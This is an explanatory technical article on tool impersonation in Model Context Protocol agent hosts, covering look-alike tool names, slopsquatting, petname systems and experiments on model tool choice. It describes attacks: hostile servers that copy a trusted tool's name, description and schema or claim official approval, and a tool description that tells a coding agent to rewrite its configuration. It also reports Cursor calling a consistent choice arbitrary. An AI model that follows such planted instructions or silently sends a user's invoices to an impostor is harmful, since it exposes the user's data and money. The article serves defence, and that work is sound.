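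When Yang and colleagues asked Cursor why it had picked one of two tools with identical descriptions, the reply was that the choice was arbitrary. But a random choice would pick the malicious tool 15 times in a row only about once in 33,000 attempts, so something consistently favoured it. The cause may have been the order of the list or, as Yang and colleagues suspect, a built-in default. In a related test, a malicious server took a trusted server's name and also succeeded every time. In the example they show, however, the tool's description included an instruction to prefer it for certain files, so the name may not have been the main cause.

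The two benchmarks can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues spread their attack over many tools and used a suffix that a model might read as an old version. Yang and colleagues repeated a single imitation, so their 100% shows that one pair of names can fool an agent reliably, but not how often other pairs would. Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested, and neither result should replace a test of the model a host runs.

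### Names that models invent

A model sometimes invents a package name that nobody has registered. An attacker can register that name and wait for another model to invent it too. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation called this attack *slopsquatting* in 2025. It is especially dangerous for coding agents, because they often install packages without asking.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, then checked the names of the packages the code needed against lists of real packages. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% matched no real package, and these included 205,474 distinct invented names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Both rates are minimums, because an invented name that someone had already registered counted as real.

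An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if models produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and 39% in none. Comparing spellings would catch few of the invented names, since only about 13% were within one or two characters of a real package's name.

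In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) found that models with higher scores on a standard programming test tended to invent fewer packages. But an invented name can spread widely once it is written down. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist, and uploaded an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba told users of one of its projects to install it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security described an invented JavaScript package, `react-codeshift`, that had spread through instruction files for agents into more than 200 code repositories. He registered the name before an attacker could.

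A host can easily stop invented tool names by refusing any call to a tool that isn't on its list, as Iyer's resolver does. But package catalogues and server registries are open, so an attacker can register a look-alike name, which will then pass a check that the name exists. For these, a host can limit the agent to packages and servers that a person has already approved, and ask about anything else.

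### A screening order

The cheapest and most certain checks should come first. When a new server connects, a host can take its tools through these steps:

1. **Normalise.** Refuse tool names with characters outside MCP's recommended set. Then make a copy of each name for comparison only, in which hyphens, underscores and dots count as the same character and endings such as `_v1` are gone. The host still needs the original name to make the call, and if it renames tools for the model, it can create new collisions by itself.
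2. **Compare skeletons** with those of the names already in use, with the two treatments of capital letters described above.
3. **Compare edit distance.** A limit of one change for short names and two for longer ones is a sensible start.
4. **Compare meaning.** Software can turn each name and description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. A high similarity suggests that the model could use either tool for the same request.
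5. **Reject or flag.** If the first two steps find a match with another provider's tool, the host should keep the new tool from the model until someone has given the two providers distinct labels. A match in the third or fourth step justifies only a flag.

The later steps raise many false alarms. If a host has 300 tools and the user connects a server with 20 more, the host has 6,000 pairs to compare. Wrongly flagging one pair in a thousand would give the user six warnings for one harmless server. After a few such servers, the user will probably approve everything without reading the warnings. Similar meanings are especially common among legitimate tools, because two ticket systems both have to create tickets. The host can reduce false alarms by ignoring pairs from the same provider and by flagging only tools that can send data, spend money or change records.

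Look-alike checks can also flag a company's own names. Chrome's warning can block an address that a business registered to keep it from impostors, unless the business redirects it to its main site. A host would have the same problem with an accounting firm whose main server and test server have similar names. If both names belong to the same verified domain, the host can safely skip the comparison.

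Screening also works only if the host has the real name to compare against. If the business owner connects the impostor first, or never connects her accountants' real server, the host's list contains nothing similar. Chrome partly covers this case with its list of popular domains, and a host could check new names against a public registry of servers. That would protect customers of large software companies, but a local accounting firm is unlikely to be listed.

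## Giving tools and agents local names: petname systems

To recognise an imitation of the accounting firm, a host needs a record of which server is really the firm's. The business owner knows which one it is, or can ask the firm. In a *petname system*, she gives the server a name of her own, and the host links that name to the server's identifier. Because the name is private, a squatter gains nothing by registering it first.

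The host should hold the local names because, as Iyer points out, a resolver that checks only one registry can't detect name collisions between servers.

### Three kinds of name

Mark Miller and his colleagues developed petnames at Electric Communities, a company that built online worlds. According to *Security Usability of Petname Systems* (Ferdous, Jøsang and colleagues), Jonathan Shapiro described a version for managing software configurations in 2000, and Miller set out the full structure a few months later. Most later work builds on an introduction to petnames by Marc Stiegler, a visiting researcher at HP Labs. iang's *Marc Stiegler* (2005) welcomed that introduction because petnames had until then spread mostly by word of mouth.

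*Pet Names* gives Stiegler's definitions:

- A *key* is an identifier that is unique everywhere and hard to forge. Nobody has to remember it.
- A *nickname* is the name that the key's owner chooses for itself. Everyone can use and remember it, but other owners can choose the same one.
- A *petname* is the name that one user gives to one key. It is memorable and unique for that user, and it means nothing to anyone else.

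Only software handles the keys, so it doesn't matter if two of them look alike to a person. Stiegler also accepted the full path of a file on a particular computer as a key, even though it isn't cryptographic. Such paths suit MCP servers that run on the user's machine.

Nicknames are the part of a petname system that people misunderstand most often. A common name like John Smith is obviously shared, but an unusual name can seem unique until somebody has a reason to copy it. Stiegler gives the example of a program that calls itself Quicken, after the accounting software, and asks for the user's Quicken password.

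Each kind of name has two of the three properties in Zooko's triangle, and the system as a whole provides all three. The firm's nickname helps the owner find the firm. After that, she types "our accountants" and the host looks up the key. The petname isn't global, so it wouldn't work for her customers if she printed it on a letterhead.

### Why the link must run in both directions

A browser bookmark maps a private name to a site. That protects a user who opens her bank's site through the bookmark, but not one who clicks a link in an email, because the browser doesn't check whether she has bookmarked the page she reaches. A petname system also maps keys back to names, so whenever it receives a key, it displays the user's name for that key if she has assigned one.

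The backward lookup catches look-alikes without comparing spellings. Suppose a user has named PayPal's site and a fraudulent shop sends her to `paypa1.com`. That site has a different key, so no petname appears. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Petnames* (2006) noted that she gets a further clue when the software asks her to name a site she remembers naming already.

For the same reason, Stiegler required exactly one petname per key and one key per petname. If a key had two petnames, the software would have no way to choose which to display. If one petname covered two keys, the user couldn't tell which one she had reached.

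Petnames protect the user because they look different from every other name on the screen, so she knows that she wrote them herself. They don't have to be secret. Miller wrote in the discussion at Schneier on Security, "My petname for my bank is 'bank'", and asked how knowing that would help an attacker. Stiegler gave the same answer to a reader of iang's post. Ferdous and colleagues list privacy among the things a petname system's security depends on, but privacy helps only if an attacker can imitate the display, and in that case the designer should fix the display.

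### The contrast with SDSI

An older proposal, *SDSI* (Rivest and Lampson, 1996), also used private names for keys but didn't require the backward lookup. Every user would keep their own table of names for public keys and publish signed entries from it. Users could then chain names. If Bob has an entry for Alice and Alice has one for her mother, a user who knows Bob can write `bob's alice's mother`. A few organisations, such as the operators of the DNS, would have names that mean the same to everyone. Rivest's *SPKI/SDSI 2.0* presents a later version as joint work with Lampson and Carl Ellison.

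In *Naming via SDSI*, Finney (2001) at first compared SDSI with Mark Miller's design, then corrected himself because SDSI doesn't translate keys back into names. Mark Miller later gave the example of a user who has saved the same key as both "Ms. Jones" and "Shirley" and receives a message that mentions the key. He asked which name the software should show. Timothy Miller, who defended SDSI in the same discussion, answered that it would show "Shirley" to someone who had saved the key as Shirley, but this covers only a key saved under one name. Mark Miller didn't think the problem was deep, and said SDSI's designers could fix it by adding a rule for choosing between names.

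### Edge names and secure introduction

A user often hears about somebody through a person she already knows. In a petname system, an *edge name* is a name that one of the user's contacts publishes for someone else. *Petnames* (Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone's contact list. Ben gets a call from an unsaved number, and his phone shows "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym" and, in smaller text, "Faculty ⇒ Dr. Nym". He has saved both his friend Alyssa and the university's faculty directory, so he can tell that the caller is Alyssa's mother, a professor. If he saves the number, his phone suggests "Jane Nym" as a petname, which he can change.

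Existing authorities can supply edge names. The DNS becomes one contact among others, so a site without a petname might appear as "dns ⇒ paypal.com". In the same example, a business directory that checks local firms supplies the name of a pizza restaurant. The business owner could use her trade association's member list the same way. The list would only give the association's own name for each firm, and she could ignore that name.

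In a *secure introduction*, one user passes a contact to another, and the second user's software receives the right key as well as a name. In Miller's scheme, as Finney describes it, messages carry the long, unambiguous identifier, and the recipient's software displays a short local name in its place. If the owner writes to her business partner about "our accountants", her software sends the firm's key, and the partner sees his own name for the firm. If he has no name for it, he sees an edge name from her.

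### What developers built, and how little they tested it

Close's *Petname Tool* describes a Firefox add-on that puts a single text field in the toolbar. On a secure site that the user hasn't named, the field is yellow and reads "untrusted". She can type a note such as "small payments", and the field then turns green and shows that note whenever she returns. The site can't change this text, whereas everything else the browser displays about a site, including its address and certificate, comes from whoever runs the site.

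Large sites use several domains and replace their keys, so Close identified a site by combining the certificate authority's key with the organisation's name and location from the certificate. This design would have shown "untrusted" for DigiNotar's false Google certificate, because the certificate came from the wrong authority. Ferdous and colleagues, who examined the add-on in 2009, say it used the site's own key, so a site with a new certificate would lose its petname. They suggest using the domain name instead, as a similar add-on called TrustBar did. A petname for a domain name survives a change of key, but if the domain lapsed, the petname would also apply to the next owner's site.

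They checked both add-ons against 18 properties that a petname system should have. The Petname Tool had 10 and TrustBar had 13. Both let users give two sites the same petname, which breaks the most important rule, and only the Petname Tool warned about it.

This was an inspection by experts and did not test ordinary users. Stiegler's abstract mentions only "informal experiments", and none of the petname projects described here reports a user study with numbers. The closest evidence concerns a different scheme, Bank of America's SiteKey, which a commenter at Schneier on Security likened to petnames. Customers chose a picture, and the bank displayed it each time before they entered a password. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues removed such pictures from a bank's login page. Of 25 customers using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords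 anyway.

Users would probably overlook a missing petname about as often. Close expected hasty users not to look, and proposed that the browser's password manager fill in a password only on its own site. A host can apply the same idea by refusing to send invoices, payments or passwords to a server without a petname. The owner's attention then matters when she names the server, and much less on later calls.

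*Implementation of a Petnames System in an existing chat application* (Tallon, Lemmer-Webber and Farmer, 2025) is the most recent account of building such a system. Their program, Goblin Chat, could always verify which address a message came from, but it displayed whatever name the sender had chosen, so a stranger could appear as a second "Ben". They added a two-way table of petnames and addresses, saved on the user's computer. Petnames now appear in a solid box, and self-chosen names in a dashed box with a question mark. When a user enters a petname in a message, the program sends the address, and each recipient's copy of the program translates the address into a name.

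Goblin Chat also draws a cartoon monster for each contact, which it computes from the contact's address and a random number that never leaves the user's computer. The number of possible monsters is limited, so without the random number an attacker could generate addresses until one produced Ben's monster. Criminals do the same with cryptocurrency addresses, generating them until the visible first and last characters match those of another address.

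The petname table was easy to build, but edge names were harder because the developers had to decide who may receive a user's list of names, how to update it when people are offline, and what happens when sharing stops. In Goblin Chat, shared names disappear from searches if nobody has updated them for 30 days, partly because an old list might reveal a transgender person's former name. Tallon and colleagues say the system still needs user testing, especially to see whether people can tell the kinds of name apart.

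*The GNU Name System* (Schanzenbach, 2023) specifies GNS, an alternative to the DNS that uses petnames. Every user can run zones, each identified by a public key. A name that ends in the encoded key works everywhere but is too long to remember. If a user gives a zone the petname `pet.gns.alt`, she can reach a record in it as `example.pet.gns.alt`, but only on her own system. A zone's owner can publish a nickname as a suggested petname. GNS has two compatible implementations and runs on GNUnet, a peer-to-peer network.

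Two of its rules are useful for hosts. If two entries in the user's table match a name equally well, the resolver must return an error instead of picking one. If the table has an entry for a name, the resolver must not fall back to the DNS, even if local resolution fails, so the name can't resolve to a stranger as `payroll.corp` could.

### Petnames for the two invoice tools

Here is a host's table for the business owner. The second server is the currency converter, whose developer has copied the accounting firm's nickname. The owner has just connected the third server and hasn't named it yet.

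| Identifier (shortened here) | Nickname | Petname | Name shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `9c41…e07b` | Acme Accounting | our accountants | `our-accountants__send_invoice` |
| `52fd…18aa` | Acme Accounting | currency converter | `currency-converter__send_invoice` |
| `d3b0…94c6` | Acme Accounting | none | None until she names it |

She named the second server after the job she uses it for, so its invoicing tool now looks out of place to her and perhaps to the model. When the model calls `our-accountants__send_invoice`, the host looks up the identifier in the table and forwards the call. One petname covers all of a server's tools, so she only has to name a handful of servers instead of hundreds of tools.

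The host can also use the table to label incoming messages. If the currency converter returns a notice that begins "Acme Accounting has a new bank account", the host should label it as coming from "currency converter" for both the owner and the model. The host should base this label on the connection that delivered the notice, because the text could name any sender.

When a host uses a petname as part of a tool name, it may have to convert some characters. "Our accountants", for example, contains a space, which MCP's recommended character set excludes. The host should then check that no two converted petnames are the same. The separator between the server label and the tool's own name can also cause collisions. If the separator is two underscores, a server labelled `acme` with a tool called `test__pay` produces the same string as a server labelled `acme__test` with a tool called `pay`. Forbidding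 underscores in labels prevents this.

Tool names are also limited in length. ToolUniverse's *MCP Tool Name Shortening* describes calls that fail because the full name exceeds 64 characters. Claude Code builds names in the form `mcp__{server_name}__{tool_name}`, so a 64-character limit leaves 57 characters for the server and tool names combined. A host that shortens long names must not cut off the part that distinguishes one server from another.

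### Who chooses the prefix

A prefix protects the owner only if a stranger can't choose it, and in many hosts the user controls it. A bug report for Drupal, a system for building websites, advises users to shorten the prefix by changing the server's name from `drupal-local` to `dl` in their own settings, which doesn't involve the server. By contrast, Tzolov's *Interface McpToolNamePrefixGenerator* describes a component of the Spring AI programming library that can also use what the server sends when it connects. If a programmer takes the prefix from the name the server gives itself, the prefix is a nickname, which the currency converter can copy. If the host adds a number to separate the two servers, the number shows only which one connected first.

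A prefix can't help users tell tools apart if they don't see it. In *agent*, Fenner describes a change to the code editor Zed that prefixed tool names for the model but still showed users the server's own names, so the model could distinguish two `send_invoice` tools but the user couldn't. Adobe's *tool naming conventions* tells users that they can generally ignore the prefix because the agent chooses the server. That is reasonable when one company runs all the servers, but when a stranger runs one of them, users who ignore the prefix are ignoring the only part of the name that the stranger doesn't control. The host also has to use the prefix when it calls the tool, which Cursor did not do when *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* examined it in 2025.

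### The first meeting

If the owner connects the impostor and names it "our accountants", the host will send it every invoice. Close acknowledged that his tool didn't help with new relationships. Timothy Miller replied to this kind of objection that people meet in some existing context, and that phishers mostly imitate well-known sites, which their victims have usually named already. His argument is weaker for agents, because an owner who has been the firm's client for ten years may still be connecting its server for the first time.

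The identifier should therefore reach her by a route that an impostor doesn't control. Schanzenbach's example is a bank that posts its customers a letter with a QR code containing its key. An accounting firm could print such a code on its contract. Scanning is also safer than typing, since a person copying a long key by hand will make mistakes. If she can't get the identifier by a safe route, an edge name from a directory she trusts is better evidence than a nickname.

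Numbering repeated nicknames doesn't solve this problem. In Lemmer-Webber and colleagues' phone example, a second restaurant that calls itself "Pizza Piano" appears as "Pizza Piano.2". But if an impostor arrives first, the real restaurant gets the suspicious-looking number.

### Defaults that copy the nickname

Many users will accept whatever name the software suggests. Ferdous and colleagues allow the software to suggest a petname based on the nickname, as long as the user deliberately accepts it and the software warns her if it resembles one of her existing petnames. Stiegler also expected most petnames to follow the nickname. "Acme Accounting" is a good petname if the owner chose it for the right server and no other server can have it.

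Letting the host fill in the name is dangerous. Providers often publish a block of settings for users to paste into the host's configuration file, and the block includes a label for the server. The label looks like the user's choice, but the provider wrote it. These files are commonly in JSON, and when two entries in a JSON file have the same label, most software silently keeps only the later one. An impostor's block labelled `acme-accounting` could then replace the firm's entry. A host can prevent this by refusing duplicate labels and asking the user to name each new server herself, perhaps with the question "What will you use this for?"

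### Petnames in messages and shared tables

Two agents will often have different petnames for the same company. If the owner's agent asks her partner's agent to "check with our accountants", the partner's agent may have no such name or may use it for another firm. Goblin Chat avoids this by replacing petnames with addresses before it sends a message. Replacing them is harder with an agent, because a model writes ordinary prose in which the host can't always tell a petname from a description.

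A notation for marking names in plain text would help. *A safe text-adventure UI and input syntax* suggests `@bob` for a petname, `?cat` for a name that something gave itself, and `@bob>carol` for Bob's name for Carol. A host could ask the model to write `@our-accountants`, then replace it with the key before sending the message. But a stranger can type the same marks. Browsers reserve part of the window that web pages can't draw on, whereas a model reads the user's words, tool definitions and strangers' messages as one stream of text. The host therefore has to remove or alter these marks in all text from outside and insert its own.

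Translation also protects privacy. If the owner's petname for a customer is "pays late", the customer shouldn't see it. MCP calls don't reveal petnames by themselves, because the host sends each server only the tool name that the server advertised. A model can still repeat a petname in a tool argument or an email, so the host should check outgoing text for petnames.

Employees of a company usually want to share names. If everyone's agent uses the finance department's entry for `payments`, one correction fixes all of them. Rivest and Lampson's SDSI supported this with names defined by reference. A user could define `tim` as whoever MIT calls Tim-Black, and the definition would change when MIT changed its entry. But anyone who can edit a company's shared table can redirect every agent in the company. SDSI also let a user attach a hash to such a reference, so that an unexpected change produced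 an error. A host could require a hash for payments and accept automatic updates for less sensitive tools.

Displaying shared names as edge names, such as "finance ⇒ payments", helps employees see whose judgement they rely on. It also helps with names from lists that come with the software. Schanzenbach notes that a GNS program with a ready-made table "effectively establishes a root zone", even though users may change it. Few users will, so the company that supplies the default list becomes a central authority in practice.

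### Effort, portability and protecting the table

ianG (2013), who had welcomed Stiegler's paper, reported in *Petnames & Zooko's triangle* that a payment system he was designing around petnames "does not deliver as yet". Every account, currency and identity needed a name, including those of everyone he dealt with. The names also clashed in conversation, because the owner of an account had her own name for it. He tried adding nicknames, but users then had two kinds of name to manage, and a fraudster could copy the nicknames.

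Rivest and Lampson had expected much less work, with a typical user accepting a key by hand perhaps 5 to 20 times and reaching everyone else through linked names. Neither figure comes from a measurement, but the work on an agent host is probably closer to their estimate, since the owner names servers and not every account behind them. The host can reduce the work further by asking for a petname only when a server is about to receive money or private data. Ferdous and colleagues recommend an alert at that moment.

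Petnames also stay on the device where the user created them. A commenter at Schneier on Security thought they would become much more popular if the same names worked at home and at the office. Copying the petname table between devices is technically easy, but it gives an attacker another place to alter it.

The table needs protection in any case. Schanzenbach makes GNS users responsible for keeping theirs uncompromised and up to date, which is hard for people who can't read a key. Agents add another risk because many can edit files, and hosts commonly store server settings in files. An attacker could use a tool description to tell a coding agent to "repair" the configuration by linking `our-accountants` to a new address. The host should keep the table where none of the agent's tools can write to it, and change an entry only when the user confirms the change outside the conversation.

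## Letting the model choose among similar tools

A petname table lets the host distinguish the accountants' server from every other server. But the model still picks the tool for a request such as "send this invoice", and a stranger's server may offer a tool for the same job.

### One honest server and one hostile one

Anbiaee and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They connected a host to an honest server and a hostile one. The honest server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and stores it in a given place. The hostile server also offered one tool, and the researchers varied three parts of its definition:

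- The name was either identical to the honest tool's or unrelated to the task.
- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or "authority-enhanced", which means that it described the same job and added claims of official approval and security.
- The schema either accepted the arguments that the task needs or asked for unrelated ones.

These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each condition, five models received ten differently worded requests for the same job, five times each. That makes 50 trials per model and condition, or 3,000 in all. Half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. The table shows how often each model picked the hostile tool in six of the conditions.

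| What the hostile tool had | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical name, compatible schema | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% | 0% |
| Identical name, copied description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Identical name, copied description, compatible schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Unrelated name, copied description, compatible schema | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
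| Unrelated name, authoritative description, compatible schema | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

In the remaining trials, the model picked the honest tool or asked the user. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 94% of trials when the hostile tool copied everything.

An identical name did almost no harm by itself. No model ever picked a hostile tool that had the right name and description but asked for unrelated arguments. The average error rate was 78% when the tool also accepted the right arguments. Mismatched arguments will therefore prevent many accidents, but an attacker can copy an argument schema as easily as a name.

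The hostile tool could also succeed under a completely different name if its description claimed official approval. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted that version, but when the tool also copied the honest tool's name and arguments, claiming approval succeeded 26% of the time on Claude, compared with 6% for an exact copy. The claims may have given the model a reason to prefer one tool, whereas two identical descriptions gave it no basis for choosing without asking the user.

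Small changes to the test affected error rates a lot. Anbiaee and colleagues repeated the last condition in the table with five unrelated names, and GPT-5.4's error rate averaged 25% instead of 4%, although one of the names produced no errors. They also let the hostile server offer ten tools instead of one. In the condition with an identical or nearly identical name, a compatible schema and an unrelated description, this raised Qwen3.7 Max's error rate from 40% to 100% but reduced DeepSeek V3's from 28% to zero. All these figures come from one task, and several of the companies have since released newer models, so they are a poor guide to the error rate in any particular host.

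### Why the copied tool won every time

In the fully copied condition, the model had almost nothing to distinguish the tools by, yet it picked the wrong one 50 times out of 50. Chance can't explain that result, or the 15 out of 15 that Yang and colleagues found for near-identical names.

When a model favors one of several similar tools, the most likely cause is the tool's position in the list. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano pairs of identical listings and required them to call one. Both models picked the first-listed tool roughly 86% of the time. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* reports an even stronger effect for tools that place orders, with all five models picking the first tool in at least 92% of trials when the two differed only in their server names or tool names.

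Models don't always favour the first tool. In Wang's exploratory tests with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first-listed tool only 21% of the time. But it always picked the first one in the order-placing test, whether the tools differed in server name, tool name or description. The preferred position seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model, so an auditor can't look it up in a published table.

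Anbiaee and colleagues don't report whether they varied the order of the two tools. If the hostile tool was always in the favoured position, swapping the two might have reduced 100% to nearly zero. The 100% figure is therefore not evidence that a copy beats the original, but it does show that three of the models chose between equally good matches without telling the user, which is bad enough for the business owner. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found that the code editor Cursor, for instance, listed tools in the order of the servers in the configuration file, so her invoices could depend on which server she added first.

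They also don't report whether the model saw a label for each provider. Three models picked the copy every time, even when the request stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, so they either saw no useful label or ignored one. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a provider prefix would help. A host could also misroute a call after the model chose correctly, but that can't easily explain these results. A host that always sent calls for a duplicate name to the hostile server would have done so when the schemas differed as well.

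The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the 100% figure. A fixed order throughout wouldn't explain why four of the models did worse when the same unrelated name came with claims of official approval instead of a copied description.

### What sways a model between equivalent tools

To separate the effect of a tool's definition from the effect of its position, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* uses a standard statistical model of choice. The probability that the model picks tool *i* is

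exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the feature under test and 0 if not, and γᵢ depends only on the tool's position. With position held equal, a tool with the feature is e^β times as likely to be chosen as a tool without it. Among effects clearly distinguishable from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for schema changes, or odds of about 46 to 1, and 1.48 for server names, or about 4 to 1. Tool names had a clear effect in only 6 of 29 estimates.

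Small differences in a schema can determine which tool a model chooses. Renaming one email tool's `to` argument to `recipient_id` cut that tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10% when the other tool kept `to`. The new name probably suggests a database number instead of an email address, because renaming the argument to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Models also chose tools with separate arguments more often than tools that took a single object containing them all.

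In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten groups of five interchangeable services and found that changes to the descriptions mattered most and changes to the arguments mattered least. This seems to contradict the other study, but they scrambled only the text that explains each argument, whereas the other study changed the arguments' names and structure. In their data, the best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description resembled the user's request, but this left more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest may come from training. When they trained a small model further on text full of one provider's tool descriptions, that provider's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

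A provider can also win calls from a rival without copying anything, by praising its own tool in the listing. Wang added praise such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" to one of two equivalent listings. Combining four kinds of praise raised that tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable specification raised it about as much as a single superlative did. Praise also led GPT-5.4-nano, the smaller model, to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, the model picked it in 51% of trials with praise and 16% without.

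### How small error rates add up

Several cells in the table of results contain 0%, but 50 trials can't show that a model never makes a mistake. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true error rates that fit the data. For *n* trials without an error, its upper limit is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For 50 trials this gives 7.1%. An agent also makes many calls, and if each one fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At GPT-5.4's 4% failure rate for a tool with an unrelated name and an authoritative description, the chance of at least one failure in 100 such calls would be 98%.

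| Error rate per call | Chance of at least one error in 100 calls | Trials without an error needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | 93 |
| 1% | 63% | 381 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3,838 |

The last column assumes that every trial adds new information, but repeating a request adds less than trying a new one. In the last condition of the experiment, Qwen3.7 Max picked the hostile tool in 20% of trials and made the same choice in all five runs of each request, so it must have failed every time on two of the ten requests and never on the others. A user who habitually phrased her request in one of those two ways would have every call sent to the attacker's tool.

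If repeating a request added no information, zero errors on ten requests would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 28%. An auditor should therefore use the available trials to test many different requests, tool names and list orders instead of repeating a few. For payments, even an error rate of one in a thousand may be too high, and ruling out a higher rate takes almost 4,000 trials without an error. It is much easier to arrange the tool list so that the model doesn't have to choose between providers.

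### Overlap without an attacker

Most tools that share a name do so by coincidence. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 775 of 12,643 tools, or about 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared names were `search`, `get_user` and `execute_query`, followed by equally ordinary ones such as `list_tables`, `update_task` and `send_message`. Someone who connected 20 of the survey's 1,470 servers at random would have about a 7% chance of getting two tools called `search`. The chance is probably higher for real users, because they tend to connect servers for related work.

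Tools with different names can also overlap in function. Microsoft's list of web search tools includes `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `brave_web_search`. Any of them will work for many questions, but the model's choice determines which company sees the query.

Tools with the same name usually take different arguments. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* counted 169 tools called `send_email` with 78 different sets of arguments, and the most common set covered only 15% of the tools. A call meant for one tool will therefore often fail on another with the same name, as it did for the Cursor user whose Obsidian call went to GitHub. A visible failure like this is much better than sending an email from the wrong account.

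Complete copies of tools seem to be rare. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the npm packages in the official registry. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which only 10 repeated another tool's name and description exactly. After removing those, Afsar found no tool whose wording closely resembled that of a tool on a different server.

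When a new server's tool matches a known one in every part, the match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. The host can withhold the new tool until the user has looked at it, and this will harm few honest providers. The main exception is a user who connects the same server twice, perhaps for a work account and a private one. The definitions should then be identical, and only the user's own labels can tell the two tools apart.

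Afsar's sample of 400 servers can't show how many copies the registry contains. If one of the registry's 7,258 eligible servers had a copy among the others, a random sample of that size would include both only about 3 times in 1,000. It would also miss imitators who copy a server's code but rewrite its descriptions. Afsar cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found widespread copying of code among MCP projects.

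### Names that models use well

A host that renames tools for the model can also choose names that the model handles well. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, describe a way to find them:

1. Give the model a tool's description and ask it for a name, 32 times.
2. For each suggestion, count how many of the others are nearly the same. Two suggestions count as nearly the same if their edit distance is at most a fifth of the longest suggestion's length.
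3. Keep the suggestion with the highest count.

The idea is that a model keeps returning to names that were common in its training data. On a test of choosing between tools with overlapping functions, the new, automatically chosen names raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 70.4%. Names chosen by two human programmers did almost as well, at 69.3%, and better than the automatic ones for two of the other three models. Among Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes, calls to tools that don't exist fell by 80%, while confusion between tools with similar functions fell by only 24%. Larger models generally gained less.

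People also tend to prefer familiar names. Three annotators compared old and new names for 199 tools without knowing which was which. They preferred the new name in about half of their answers and the old one in about a tenth.

But a familiar name describes the job and usually leaves out the provider. The method turned `ProductComparison` into `compare_options`, which many shopping services could use. It can also give two tools the same name if their descriptions are similar, so Lee and colleagues needed an extra rule to resolve these collisions. A host can use a familiar name for the job and identify the provider in the prefix, as in `our-accountants__send_invoice`.

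### Putting the provider in the name

A prefix from the petname table gives the model a fact that an impostor can't copy, and adds only a few tokens per tool. OpenAI's Codex CLI merged tool namespacing in April 2026, according to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026). The host's own tools need the same protection. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives the example of a malicious server that registers a tool called `read_file` to attract calls meant for the host's built-in file reader.

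There is little evidence that models make good use of prefixes. In the order-placing test, the models still took the first tool when the server names differed. However, the requests never mentioned a provider, so the models had nothing to match with the server name. The models chose much better when only one tool could handle part of a request. Asked to email one person and copy in another, all five models picked the tool with a `cc` argument, even when it came second.

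A prefix will therefore probably work well if the owner writes "send this through our accountants". If she writes only "send this invoice", a person would take `our-accountants` as a strong hint, but a model might still choose a tool by its position in the list. An auditor should test both kinds of request, with the tools in both orders.

Shuffling the list of tools wouldn't solve the problem, because it would turn a consistent mistake into an occasional one, which is harder to notice. It would also waste money by keeping hosts from reusing cached input to the model, which is partly why the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers keep their tools in a fixed order.

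Blankenstein and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which a small model selects every tool that could do the job and the host then picks one at random. Random choice is fair to competing providers, but the owner wants her own accountants to get every invoice. If an attacker offered nine copies of their tool, they would receive nine invoices out of ten.

### Offering fewer tools

A model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The owner added the second server for its currency converter, so the host could offer the model that server's converter but not its `send_invoice`, which would remove the ambiguity for this one job.

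Shorter lists also help in general. Microsoft's survey quotes OpenAI's advice to aim for fewer than 20 functions, although the limit was 128. The largest server in the survey had 256 tools. In tests that didn't involve tools, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' answers drifted toward the start of the list as the number of options grew, so order may matter more in longer lists.

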